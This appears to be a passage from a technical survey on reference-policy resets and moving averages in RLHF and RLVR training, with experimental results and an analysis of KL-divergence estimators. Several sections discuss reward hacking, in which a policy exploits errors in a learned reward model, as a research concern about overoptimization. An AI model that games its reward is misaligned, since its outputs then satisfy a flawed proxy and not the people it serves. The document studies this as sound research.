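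The experiments on real text mostly used either μ = 0.6 at every step or a hard reset every 512 steps. With μ = 0.6, an old reference's weight falls to about 1% after five steps, so the reference is almost the current policy. The hard reset instead keeps the reference fixed for 512 steps at a time.

TR-DPO was tested against ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation, using Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. TR-DPO with hard resets won more comparisons than it lost in five of the six combinations of model and task, and the EMA version did so in three. The margins were often small for samples of 500 prompts. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the hard-reset version won 49.4% of the summarisation comparisons and lost 41.0%, while the EMA version won 40.0% and lost 47.8%.

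The gains were larger for Llama3-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, was 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with an EMA reference and 27.7% with hard resets. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from an earlier paper whose set-up they had copied, so differences in implementation may account for part of the gap.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) brought the EMA reference to RLHF with a learned reward model. They trained Gemma 7B with a form of REINFORCE and subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. Their reference moved much more slowly than TR-DPO's, with μ = 0.01 at each step.

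Ramé and colleagues expected two benefits from using a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. First, the penalty loosens automatically, tying the policy to the SFT model early in training and allowing larger changes as the average moves away from that model. Second, a model with averaged weights often performs better than the latest checkpoint, so a penalty towards the average can work like distillation from a slightly better teacher. Unlike the fixed soup in *SALSA*, this average keeps changing during training.

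### Resets in long runs with a checker

Resets became more prominent in RLVR, where developers often train for thousands of steps. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following, all scored by programs. The team used GRPO with a β of only 0.0001, but found that the KL term could still come to dominate the loss and leave little room for further updates.

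The team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. At each reset, they also cleared the state of the optimizer, AdamW. AdamW bases each step partly on running averages of past gradients, so gradients computed against the old reference would otherwise have kept influencing training for a while.

The first reset gives the clearest evidence. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they instead reset the reference and the optimizer and continued with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. This supports resetting both together, but does not show which of the two made the difference. The later stages also changed the data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt or the maximum response length, so the final model's gains, which include an average of 14.7% on maths, are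 weak evidence for the effect of resets alone.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a fixed schedule instead. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, rewarding correct answers and the required format. It set β to 0.001 and copied the policy into the reference every 400 steps. Each step had 512 responses, so each reference was used for about 205,000 responses. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 stages, so β/k would be about 0.00004 if each stage had reached its optimum.

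R1-Zero's developers explain that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration with stability. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that large gains in RLVR are possible with resets, but it doesn't show that the resets caused the gains, because they were only one part of the training method.

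The developers were more cautious with learned reward models. In a later stage of training the main R1 model, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. They did not rely on the KL penalty to make longer training safe.

The KL divergence can also trigger a reset. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to reason in languages such as French and Thai instead of English. The initial model reasoned mostly in English, so penalizing divergence from it worked against this goal. They reset the reference whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2, with β = 0.001. The threshold limits how far the model can move between resets, but not how many resets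 can occur.

### How an EMA reference changes the dynamics

Zhang and Ba analyse a reference that follows the policy continuously. They define the *lag* as the difference between the two sets of weights, δ = θ − θ_ref, and write η = 1 − μ for the share of the old average that remains after each update.

For a small lag, the KL divergence is approximately ½·δᵀFδ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its weights. The gradient of this expression is Fδ, so a training step with learning rate α and reward gradient g is

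θ_new = θ + α·(g − β·Fδ).

Now take one direction in which F simply multiplies a change in the weights by a number λ, called an eigenvalue. A large λ means that small changes in that direction alter the output a lot. Subtracting the EMA update from the training step gives the new lag in that direction:

δ_new = (η − αβλ)·δ + α·g.

If g stays constant, the lag settles when the factor η − αβλ is between −1 and 1. The upper limit always holds because η is below 1. The lower limit requires αβλ to be less than 1 + η. The direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the hardest to keep stable, so the condition for the whole model is

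αβλ_max < 1 + η.

When αβλ_max is below η, the lag approaches its final value smoothly. Between η and 1 + η, it overshoots at each step but still settles. Above 1 + η, it grows without limit. With η = 0.99 the threshold is 1.99, and the same equation gives 2 for a frozen reference, so moving the reference slowly barely reduces stability.

The equation also shows how an EMA reference differs from a weak penalty. Once the lag has settled, it equals

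δ = α·g/(1 − η + αβλ),

and both models move by (1 − η)·δ per step. Suppose that η is 0.99 and αβλ is 0.01. The policy then moves at half the speed that it would have without a penalty, and it continues for as long as the reward gradient remains. With a frozen reference, η is 1 and the final speed is zero, because the growing penalty eventually cancels the reward gradient. A frozen reference acts like a spring that stops the policy at some distance, while an EMA reference acts more like friction.

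This analysis assumes that the lag is small and that g and F change very slowly. It also uses plain gradient steps, whereas AdamW and similar optimizers rescale each step. The stability condition is therefore useful for understanding how the settings interact, but it doesn't give a precise limit for a real run.

### Separating the moving reference from the new estimator

*EMA Policy Gradient* combines an EMA reference with a new top-k estimator, which calculates the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and estimates the rest by sampling. Zhang and Ba tested the combination on tasks with checkable answers, so their results do not show how it behaves under a learned reward model.

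In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer questions with a search engine. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, ordinary GRPO scored 29.7%. Switching to a moving reference, with no other change, raised this to 34.5%. Adding the top-k estimator, with forward KL in place of reverse KL, raised it to 45.8%. The moving reference therefore accounts for 4.8 of the 16.1 points gained.

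The average over seven question sets follows a similar pattern. GRPO scored 31.2%, rising to 34.8% with the EMA reference and 42.3% with both changes. The EMA reference alone helped more on some sets than on others. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that require several facts, it raised the score only from 27.4% to 27.7%.

These figures measure the effect of adding the moving reference before changing the estimator. Zhang and Ba also varied η with the top-k estimator already in place. The best setting, η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps, outperformed a frozen reference. So the EMA reference seems to help with either estimator, though most of the gain on these tasks came from how they calculated the penalty.

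The two techniques' contributions to the maths results are harder to separate. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 problems scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. The average over six maths benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the OlympiadBench gain to both techniques, but its experiments section attributes it to the EMA reference. It is therefore safer to treat the 3.1-point gain as the effect of the full method.

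An EMA reference does not guarantee a good result. In the search experiment, Zhang and Ba also tried WARP, which averaged 10.6%, far below GRPO. They attribute this to WARP's penalty on whole responses, which they consider unsuitable for long reasoning. Ramé and colleagues designed WARP for RLHF, so this result does not contradict theirs.

### Entropy and pass@k

In theory, perfect resets preserve the proportions among equally rewarded responses. Each stage keeps the ratios in its own reference, so the last stage has the same ratios as the first. Entropy can still fall, because the smaller effective β concentrates probability on the responses with the highest reward.

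Real training also changes these ratios by chance, and resets can make those changes permanent. Suppose the first reference produces one correct solution four times as often as another, and random updates have raised the ratio to eight. If the reference stays frozen, the penalty pulls the ratio back towards four. After a reset, the penalty instead holds the ratio near eight, and it can drift further in the next stage.

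On maths problems, Zhang and Ba's EMA reference improved both pass@1 and pass@16 relative to GRPO, so the available measurements do not show the loss of diversity that this argument might suggest. Zhang and Ba conclude that a moving reference can reduce the fall in pass@k common in RLVR. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which is high when a model's responses share many phrases. At the same Self-BLEU, GPT-4 rated the quality of the versions with a moving reference higher than that of the ordinary methods. This indicates a better trade-off between quality and diversity, but not that the models were more diverse. They also moved further from the SFT model, and diversity fell as that distance grew.

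*Scaling Up RL* tests how the KL penalty affects entropy, but not how the resets affect it. Without a penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training. A penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the fall, as did DAPO's higher clipping limit. For maths and code, the paper reports only pass@1, so it cannot show whether the resets preserved the range of problems the model could solve.

### No fixed limit on total drift

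A frozen reference limits how far the optimal policy can move. The optimal policy must score at least as high as the reference on the penalised objective, so β times the KL divergence cannot exceed the gain in average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy is at most 1/β nats from the reference, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. Each reset raises the limit by another 1/β, so after k complete stages it is k/β, or 50 nats after five stages. An EMA reference sets no such limit, because the average keeps moving towards the policy.

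This matters most in RLHF, because resetting the reference does not give the reward model any new comparisons. Penalizing divergence from a recent policy can still keep text fluent if that policy is fluent, but it no longer keeps the trained policy near outputs on which the reward model was accurate.

A reset also copies any faults in the current policy into the new reference. During NVIDIA's third run, responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team corrected this by changing the reward to penalise responses that did not end properly. If they had only reset the reference, the KL penalty would then have favoured the repetition.

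WARP partly restores the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting model. Ramé and colleagues train several policies separately, each with its own EMA reference, and merge their weights. They then move the merged weights part of the way back towards the model that round started from. Moving them further back lowers the KL divergence and usually the reward, so developers can choose how far to go after they have seen the results of training. The drawback is that every round requires several reinforcement learning runs.

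## Whether a moving reference increases overoptimization

A moving reference sets no fixed limit on total drift, so there is a natural argument that it makes overoptimization worse. The argument has three premises:

- a reward model is reliable only for responses like those in its training data;
- moving the reference lets the policy drift further from those responses;
- the further the policy drifts, the more it exploits the reward model's errors.

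Experiments support the claims about the reward model's limited range and the extra drift. The link between drift and exploitation is weaker, because two policies can be equally far from the SFT model and still differ a lot in gold reward.

### Reward-model accuracy and drift

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of responses from the SFT model. If the reward model is too simple to match people's preferences on every response, training has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, and it favors those the SFT model produces often. A later policy produces different responses, for which a different trade-off would be better. Even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's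 responses wouldn't solve this.

They illustrate the problem with a small artificial task in which the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points accurately at first, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose and then declined.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model partway through reinforcement learning. They reuse the old comparisons but give each pair an importance weight:

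w = π(y_w)·π(y_l) / (π_SFT(y_w)·π_SFT(y_l)).

The method retrains the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. It also makes the current policy the new reference, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate on that policy's outputs.

To separate these changes, they trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the results with human-written summaries:

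| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reference | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO, restarting the optimizer and value network | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with a moved reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Moved reference and retrained reward model, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Moved reference and retrained reward model, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the reference while keeping the old reward model produced 7.9 of the full method's 12.1-point gain, even though the penalty then holds the policy near responses on which that reward model is less accurate. The comparison used one random seed, but the 7.9-point gain is probably more than noise, since ordinary PPO's win rate on this task had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three seeds.

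The retraining also made only a fairly small correction. Raw importance weights vary too widely to be useful, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become e^100 times less likely then keeps about 90% of its weight.

When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue, TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended about as far from the SFT model as ordinary DPO at β = 0.01. So at the same β, a moving reference lets the policy drift further. Developers can offset this by raising β, so the total distance in a real run depends on β, the reset interval and the length of training.

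### Resets with a learned reward model

The most detailed test comes from the 2026 experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, who used the same summarisation task, known as TL;DR. The gold model labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries from each SFT model, and these labels trained the proxy reward model. The policies then learned through a simplified GRPO, with either a fixed reference or a reset every 200 gradient steps. The win rates below are again against human-written summaries, with the gold model as the judge:

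| Model | SFT only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by about 16 points for the smaller model in each family and by 8 points for Pythia 2.8B. They made almost no difference to Qwen 1.5B, which already won 82.5% of comparisons when trained with a fixed reference. Pythia 1B trained with resets beat Pythia 2.8B trained without them.

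Resets may help simply by weakening a KL penalty that was too strong. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training Pythia 1B with a fixed reference and a range of β values, then plotting gold score against KL divergence from the initial model. No smaller β matched the results with resets.

They also tried lowering β in stages, dividing the original β by i in stage i while keeping the SFT model as the reference. By the derivation in the previous section, this schedule has the same optimum as resetting the reference at every stage, if each stage converges. It clearly improved on a constant β but still fell short of resets, so the path that training takes must matter as well as the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets do better because the penalty then keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous stage.

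This is good evidence that resets do not necessarily increase overoptimization on this task, and it is consistent with the earlier comparison of gold rewards at step 1,200.

### The flatness explanation

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead the policy to regions where the reward is *flat*, meaning that small changes to the policy's weights barely change the average reward. In a *sharp* region, small changes can lower the average reward a lot. They suspect that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, for example when some odd formatting happens to earn a high score.

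They tracked three quantities while training Pythia 1B with resets. One was the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector. Another was sharpness, which they estimated by making 32 small random changes to the weights and recording the largest fall in proxy reward. The last was the reward model's error on the current policy's own responses. For this, they sampled new pairs, asked the gold model which response was better, and calculated the average of

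−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

where r is the proxy reward and y_w is the response that the gold model prefers. If the proxy scores the better response 2 points higher, this loss is about 0.13. If it scores the better response 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13.

Just after each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. The reward then levelled off, and as training continued, the gradient norm fell, along with sharpness and the reward model's error. The next stage therefore began in a region where the reward model was more accurate, and the new reference kept the policy near it.

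The theory behind this has three steps:

1. Training with a small gradient norm favours flat maxima. Ordinary gradient descent already has some tendency to do this, mostly late in training.
2. At a flat maximum, similar responses seldom receive very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar responses have similar true rewards, a large gap between their proxy rewards must be an error.

The last step gives an explicit bound. Suppose that two responses count as similar when they are at most a distance δ apart, and that their true rewards then differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two sampled responses are similar but have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is greater than Lδ. The reward model's loss must then exceed the lowest possible loss by at least

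2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P.

If Lδ is 0.5, K is 2 and a tenth of pairs are like this, the excess is at least 2·(0.88 − 0.62)²·0.1, or about 0.013. For comparison, a reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69. The bound shows that sharp peaks imply some error, but a reward model without them can still be badly wrong.

For example, a reward model might overrate long summaries of every kind. Small changes in wording would then barely affect the score, and the policy could settle in a region where the reward is flat but inaccurate. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a low gradient norm could be misleading in such a case, though they did not see this happen in their experiments.

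The proof also relies on assumptions that do not hold for language models. It treats the policy as a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions, while a language model chooses between discrete tokens. It also requires a distance measure under which nearby responses have similar true rewards. This is plausible for summaries but less so for maths, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

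### Testing flatness directly

The gradient norm and the reward model's error falling together does not prove that one causes the other. Ackermann and colleagues therefore also penalised the gradient norm directly, with no KL penalty. Their code computes the gradient g₁ of the loss, moves the weights by a small amount ε·g₁, computes a second gradient g₂ there, and updates the policy with

g₁ + γ·(g₂ − g₁)/ε,

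where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is large where the gradient changes quickly, which steers training away from sharp regions.

With Qwen 0.5B on TL;DR, a stronger gradient penalty lowered the reward model's error. At high strength, the error fell below its starting value, so the reward model was more accurate on the new policy's responses than on the SFT model's. This never happened with resets. Resets can reduce the error within a stage, but there is no sign that they make the reward model more reliable than it was near its training data.

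The direct penalty has not reproduced the large gain from resets on TL;DR. In smaller experiments with Pythia 1B, its best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 78.1% for resets in the main comparison. The smaller experiments tested design choices and may not have used the same training length, so the two win rates are only roughly comparable. Still, resets may help partly for some other reason.

### Where resets did not help

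The results were different on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Here GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, provided the preference labels and judged the final responses:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
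| Gradient penalty, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model, about equal for the middle one and 3.6 points worse for the largest. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process with three seeds, including training the SFT and reward models. The win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with a fixed reference, and 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% with resets. The averages are almost the same, at 30.4% and 30.6%.

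Resets won on only one seed, the one with the most accurate reward model. This is consistent with the original worry, since extra freedom should help when the reward model is good and hurt when it is poor. The amount of preference data also fits this pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model's reward model was trained on only 43,008 pairs and those of the smaller models on 86,016, compared with 278,496 for TL;DR.

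Other differences could also explain the results. Ackermann and colleagues stopped the AlpacaFarm runs early, when the win rate on training prompts was highest. The 3-billion-parameter run lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval. If resets work by letting the policy settle into flat regions over several stages, the run may have been too short for them to help.

Moving the reference also did little for TR-DPO on TL;DR, where its win rate was between 1.4 points lower and 1.8 points higher than ordinary DPO's. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO has no separate reward model and so no sharp peaks for resets to avoid. If they are right, a moving reference helps preference training and RLHF for different reasons.

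### Earlier evidence from preference training

Gorbatovski and colleagues had already compared fixed and moving references at the same distance from the SFT model. They trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue with a range of β values and measured each policy's KL divergence from the original SFT model. GPT-4 then scored responses to 150 provocative prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

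At small distances, the two kinds of reference gave similar scores. As the distance grew, quality reached a higher peak with a moving reference than with a fixed one, began to fall later, and stayed higher at large distances. Lowering β with a fixed reference could not match this. The pattern also appeared in two other preference-training methods, IPO and KTO.

They then compared where TR-DPO and ordinary DPO had moved probability at about the same total KL divergence. TR-DPO gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data, so it had probably moved less probability to unfamiliar text, although the researchers could not measure all such text directly. Two policies can be equally far from the SFT model even if one has moved towards better responses and the other towards responses that nobody has judged.

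This mechanism does not explain the results with GRPO. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the probability of both responses falls because of training on a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO learns from the policy's own samples. There were also few prompts, and GPT-4's scores are only a proxy for human judgement.

Moving the reference too often did cause harm. On the same dialogue task, one pass through the data took about 1,256 steps, so the reset interval determined how many resets took place:

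| Steps between resets | Resets in the run | TR-DPO wins | TR-DPO losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19 | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0% | 35.0% |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8% | 34.6% |

The best settings moved the reference only once or twice. Moving it more often than every 16 steps made training and generation unstable. But no single interval suits every model. Llama3, for example, did well with a reset every 32 steps.

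Longer intervals also worked better in both sets of RLHF experiments. In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues suggested that this was because PPO's value network, which predicts rewards, is inaccurate for a while after each restart. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they found the same pattern in their 2026 experiments with GRPO, which has no value network. With Pythia 1B, longer intervals gave a higher gold score at the same KL divergence, though training with 400 steps per reset took a lot of compute. The flatness explanation predicts this pattern, since the gradient norm keeps falling after the reward levels off. It also suggests that NVIDIA's practice of resetting when progress stalls may sometimes be too early.

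### Resetting the policy instead

In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) tried to get more reward with less drift. Each reset returns the policy to the moving average of its weights, then returns the average to the initial model.

They first tested it on a translation task where a model translates French into English and another translates the English into German. The reward depended only on the German, so the English could deteriorate unnoticed. They measured both with BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations:

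| Method | German (rewarded) | English (not rewarded) |
|---|---|---|
| French-to-English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| REINFORCE with Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept almost all the gain in German and avoided the loss in English. The KL penalty, which here measured distance from a separate model of ordinary English, recovered only a little of that loss.

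The gain was smaller when Noukhovitch and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews with a learned sentiment reward. Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611, compared with 0.596 for PPO with a KL penalty. They measured drift by perplexity on real reviews, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting them. Perplexity was 33.32 for Elastic Reset and 33.45 for PPO, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

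These results show that undoing some drift can preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. They provide little evidence about whether a moving reference is safe, because resetting the reference does not undo any drift. The review experiment also measured drift without a gold reward, so it could not detect a fluent policy that was exploiting the sentiment model.

### What a decisive test would need

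A decisive test would compare policies at the same total KL divergence from the SFT model, not at the same β. The fixed-reference runs should include several values of β and the schedule that lowers β in stages, since that schedule came closest to matching resets.

The test should also use several reset intervals. If frequent resets do worse only because they allow more drift, the difference should disappear at equal total KL. If it remains, the time the policy spends settling within each stage has an effect separate from drift. Researchers should vary the number of comparisons used to train the reward model as well, because the AlpacaFarm results suggest that the effect of resets may depend on the reward model's accuracy.

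Experiments also need longer runs. Ackermann and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps when they compared reset intervals, which allows seven resets at 200 steps each. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had 26 stages, but its rewards came from a checker rather than a reward model. A reward model might remain accurate enough for seven stages and fail by the twentieth.

Finally, the judge should be independent of the training labels. In both the TL;DR and AlpacaFarm experiments, the model that labelled the comparisons also judged the results, so any bias in that model could raise both the proxy reward and the final score. People, or a gold model trained on separate human judgements, could check for this. They should label new responses at every reset to show whether the reward model's accuracy falls before the gold reward does.

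## Estimating the size of the KL divergence from samples

Researchers estimate the KL divergences they report for trained policies, because the sum over all possible responses has too many terms to compute. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that efficient exact methods exist for a few very simple language models but do not expect one for neural networks.

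### The exact next-token divergence

At a single position in a response, the sum has only as many terms as the vocabulary has tokens:

KL_t = Σ π(v)·log(π(v)/π_ref(v)), summed over every token v.

Whenever the policy and the reference model process a response, each computes the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. We can therefore compute KL_t, the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at position t, without sampling the token at that position. If we add up KL_t along each response and average over responses sampled from the policy, we estimate the divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses.

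The drawback is memory. According to Zhang and Ba, modern models have vocabularies of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, an 8,000-token response requires storing 1.2 billion numbers per model, or 2.4 GB at two bytes each. Storing only the probabilities of the sampled tokens takes 16 KB.

Newer code uses less memory because it never holds all the numbers at once. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that processes the vocabulary in pieces and keeps only running totals, which still gives the exact value. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), with an output layer of 131,072 tokens, the ordinary calculation failed at a length of 64K tokens, while a version that worked in chunks of 4,096 positions handled 256K with 11.6 GiB per GPU. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a chunked calculation took about as long as one that used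 only sampled tokens. Although these systems all do distillation, with a teacher in place of the reference, they make memory a weaker reason to avoid the exact next-token divergence than it used to be.

### Three formulas for sampled tokens

Much training code still stores only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post, considers this reasonable when the divergence is just a diagnostic, and compares three ways to estimate it. Let r now stand for a probability ratio instead of the reward:

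r = π_ref(y)/π(y)

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

Here y is a sample from the policy, either a single token or a whole response.

An estimator is *unbiased* if its expected value equals the true value. For k1 this follows from the definition, because KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's samples. For k3 we also need the average of r:

E[r] = Σ π(y)·π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1.

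So r − 1 averages to zero, and adding it to k1 doesn't change its expected value. The proof requires that the policy gives some probability to everything the reference can produce, and that the samples come from the policy. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates neither direction of KL when the tokens come from another source.

A KL divergence is never negative, but k1 is negative whenever the policy gives the sample a lower probability than the reference does. k3 is never negative, because it is the height of the straight line r − 1 above the curve log r. The curve bends downwards and touches the line at r = 1, so it lies below the line everywhere else, and k3 is zero only when r is 1.

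k2 is never negative either, but it is biased. To see by how much, write u for log r, so that r = e^u. Since r averages to 1,

0 = E[e^u − 1] = E[u] + E[u²]/2 + E[u³]/6 + …

The true KL is −E[u] and the average of k2 is E[u²]/2, which gives

KL = E[k2] + E[u³]/6 + …

When the policy is close to the reference, u is small and its cube is much smaller than its square, so k2 is nearly right. Schulman reaches the same conclusion from the more general fact that f-divergences, a family of measures, all have the same quadratic shape near the reference, up to a constant factor.

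### A two-outcome example

Suppose that the policy gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.193 nats. The ratio r is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, which leads to these values:

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.307 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.015 |
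| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.038 |

Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 830 samples with k1 but only about 100 with k3. k2 has the lowest variance, but its average is 11% too low however many samples we take. Its mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, is lower than k3's up to about 55 samples and higher after that. Tang and Munos (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulation in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, where k2 was more accurate than k1 at small sample sizes but then stopped improving.

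Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for both k2 and k3. With a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3. The bias of k2 rose from 0.2% to 25%, with k2 overestimating the larger KL. k3 therefore has a large advantage over k1 only when the policy is still close to the reference.

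Shah and colleagues describe k1 and k3 as the estimators most used in practice.

### When k3 becomes unreliable

Far from the reference, k3 can be much noisier than k1. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance between k1 and r − 1 is minus the sum of the two KL divergences. From this it follows that

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2·(KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)).

k3 is better than k1 only while Var(r) is less than twice the sum of the reverse and forward KL. In the example above, Var(r) is 0.56 and the limit is 0.83. But Var(r) equals Σ π_ref²/π − 1, which becomes enormous when the policy has made a token rare and the reference has not.

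Suppose training continues until the policy gives B a probability of only 0.001, while the reference still gives it 0.5. The true KL is then 0.685. When the policy does produce B, r is 500, so k3 is about 493 and k1 is −6.2. About nine in ten batches of 100 samples contain no B, and in those batches k3 averages 0.19. If a batch contains one B, k3 averages 5.1. k1 averages 0.69 with no B and 0.62 with one, both close to the true KL.

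According to *Dropout-GRPO* (2026), implementations commonly prevent overflow by limiting the log-ratio to a fixed range before taking the exponential. This reduces the spikes but biases the estimate. With a limit of 5 in either direction, k3 for B falls from 493 to 142, and the expected value of k3 falls from 0.69 to 0.33.

Schulman's derivation allows a milder correction than the one in k3. The estimator −log r + λ·(r − 1) is unbiased for any fixed λ. Schulman chose λ = 1, which gives k3, because the estimate is then never negative. The λ with the lowest variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate.

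Amini and colleagues measured these effects on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred responses. They took 512 prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation, aggregated over the prompts:

| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 10 samples per prompt |
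|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Best λ, estimated from 1,000 samples | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact next-token KL | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

k3 did worst on neutral and negative prompts. There the policy still wrote an occasional negative review, which the reference considered far more likely. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. Too few of these rare reviews in the sample would have the same effect, since k3 is about k1 − 1 when r is close to zero.

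This test calculated k3 from the ratio for a whole response, whereas most training code calculates it for each token and sums the results. Both are unbiased, but the whole-response ratio is the product of all the token ratios, so it reaches extreme values much sooner. If two tokens each have a ratio of 2.5, their k3 values add up to 1.17, while the whole-response ratio of 6.25 gives 3.42. Amini and colleagues' figures are therefore strong evidence against using whole-response k3, but much weaker evidence against using the per-token version.

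### Using the whole next-token distribution

The last row of the table shows Amini and colleagues' own method. They sample responses as usual, but at each position they replace the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL_t, then sum over positions to get the estimate for one response. This is an example of *Rao-Blackwellisation*, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given something already known, here the text so far. It keeps the expected value the same and can never increase the variance. The estimate also cannot be negative, because every KL_t is at least zero.

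In a two-token example, the first token is A or B, with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy and 0.5 each under the reference. After A, the second token has these same probabilities, and after B, the two models agree completely. The new estimate is 0.193 + 0.193 = 0.385 when the first token is A and 0.193 when it is B, which averages 0.347. Its variance is 0.006, compared with 0.645 for k1. All the remaining variance comes from sampling the first token, because that token determines the KL divergence at the second position.

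The gain on real text was smaller. The standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so the variance roughly halved, as it would with twice as many samples. The remaining variance comes from differences between the sampled texts, which this method does not remove.

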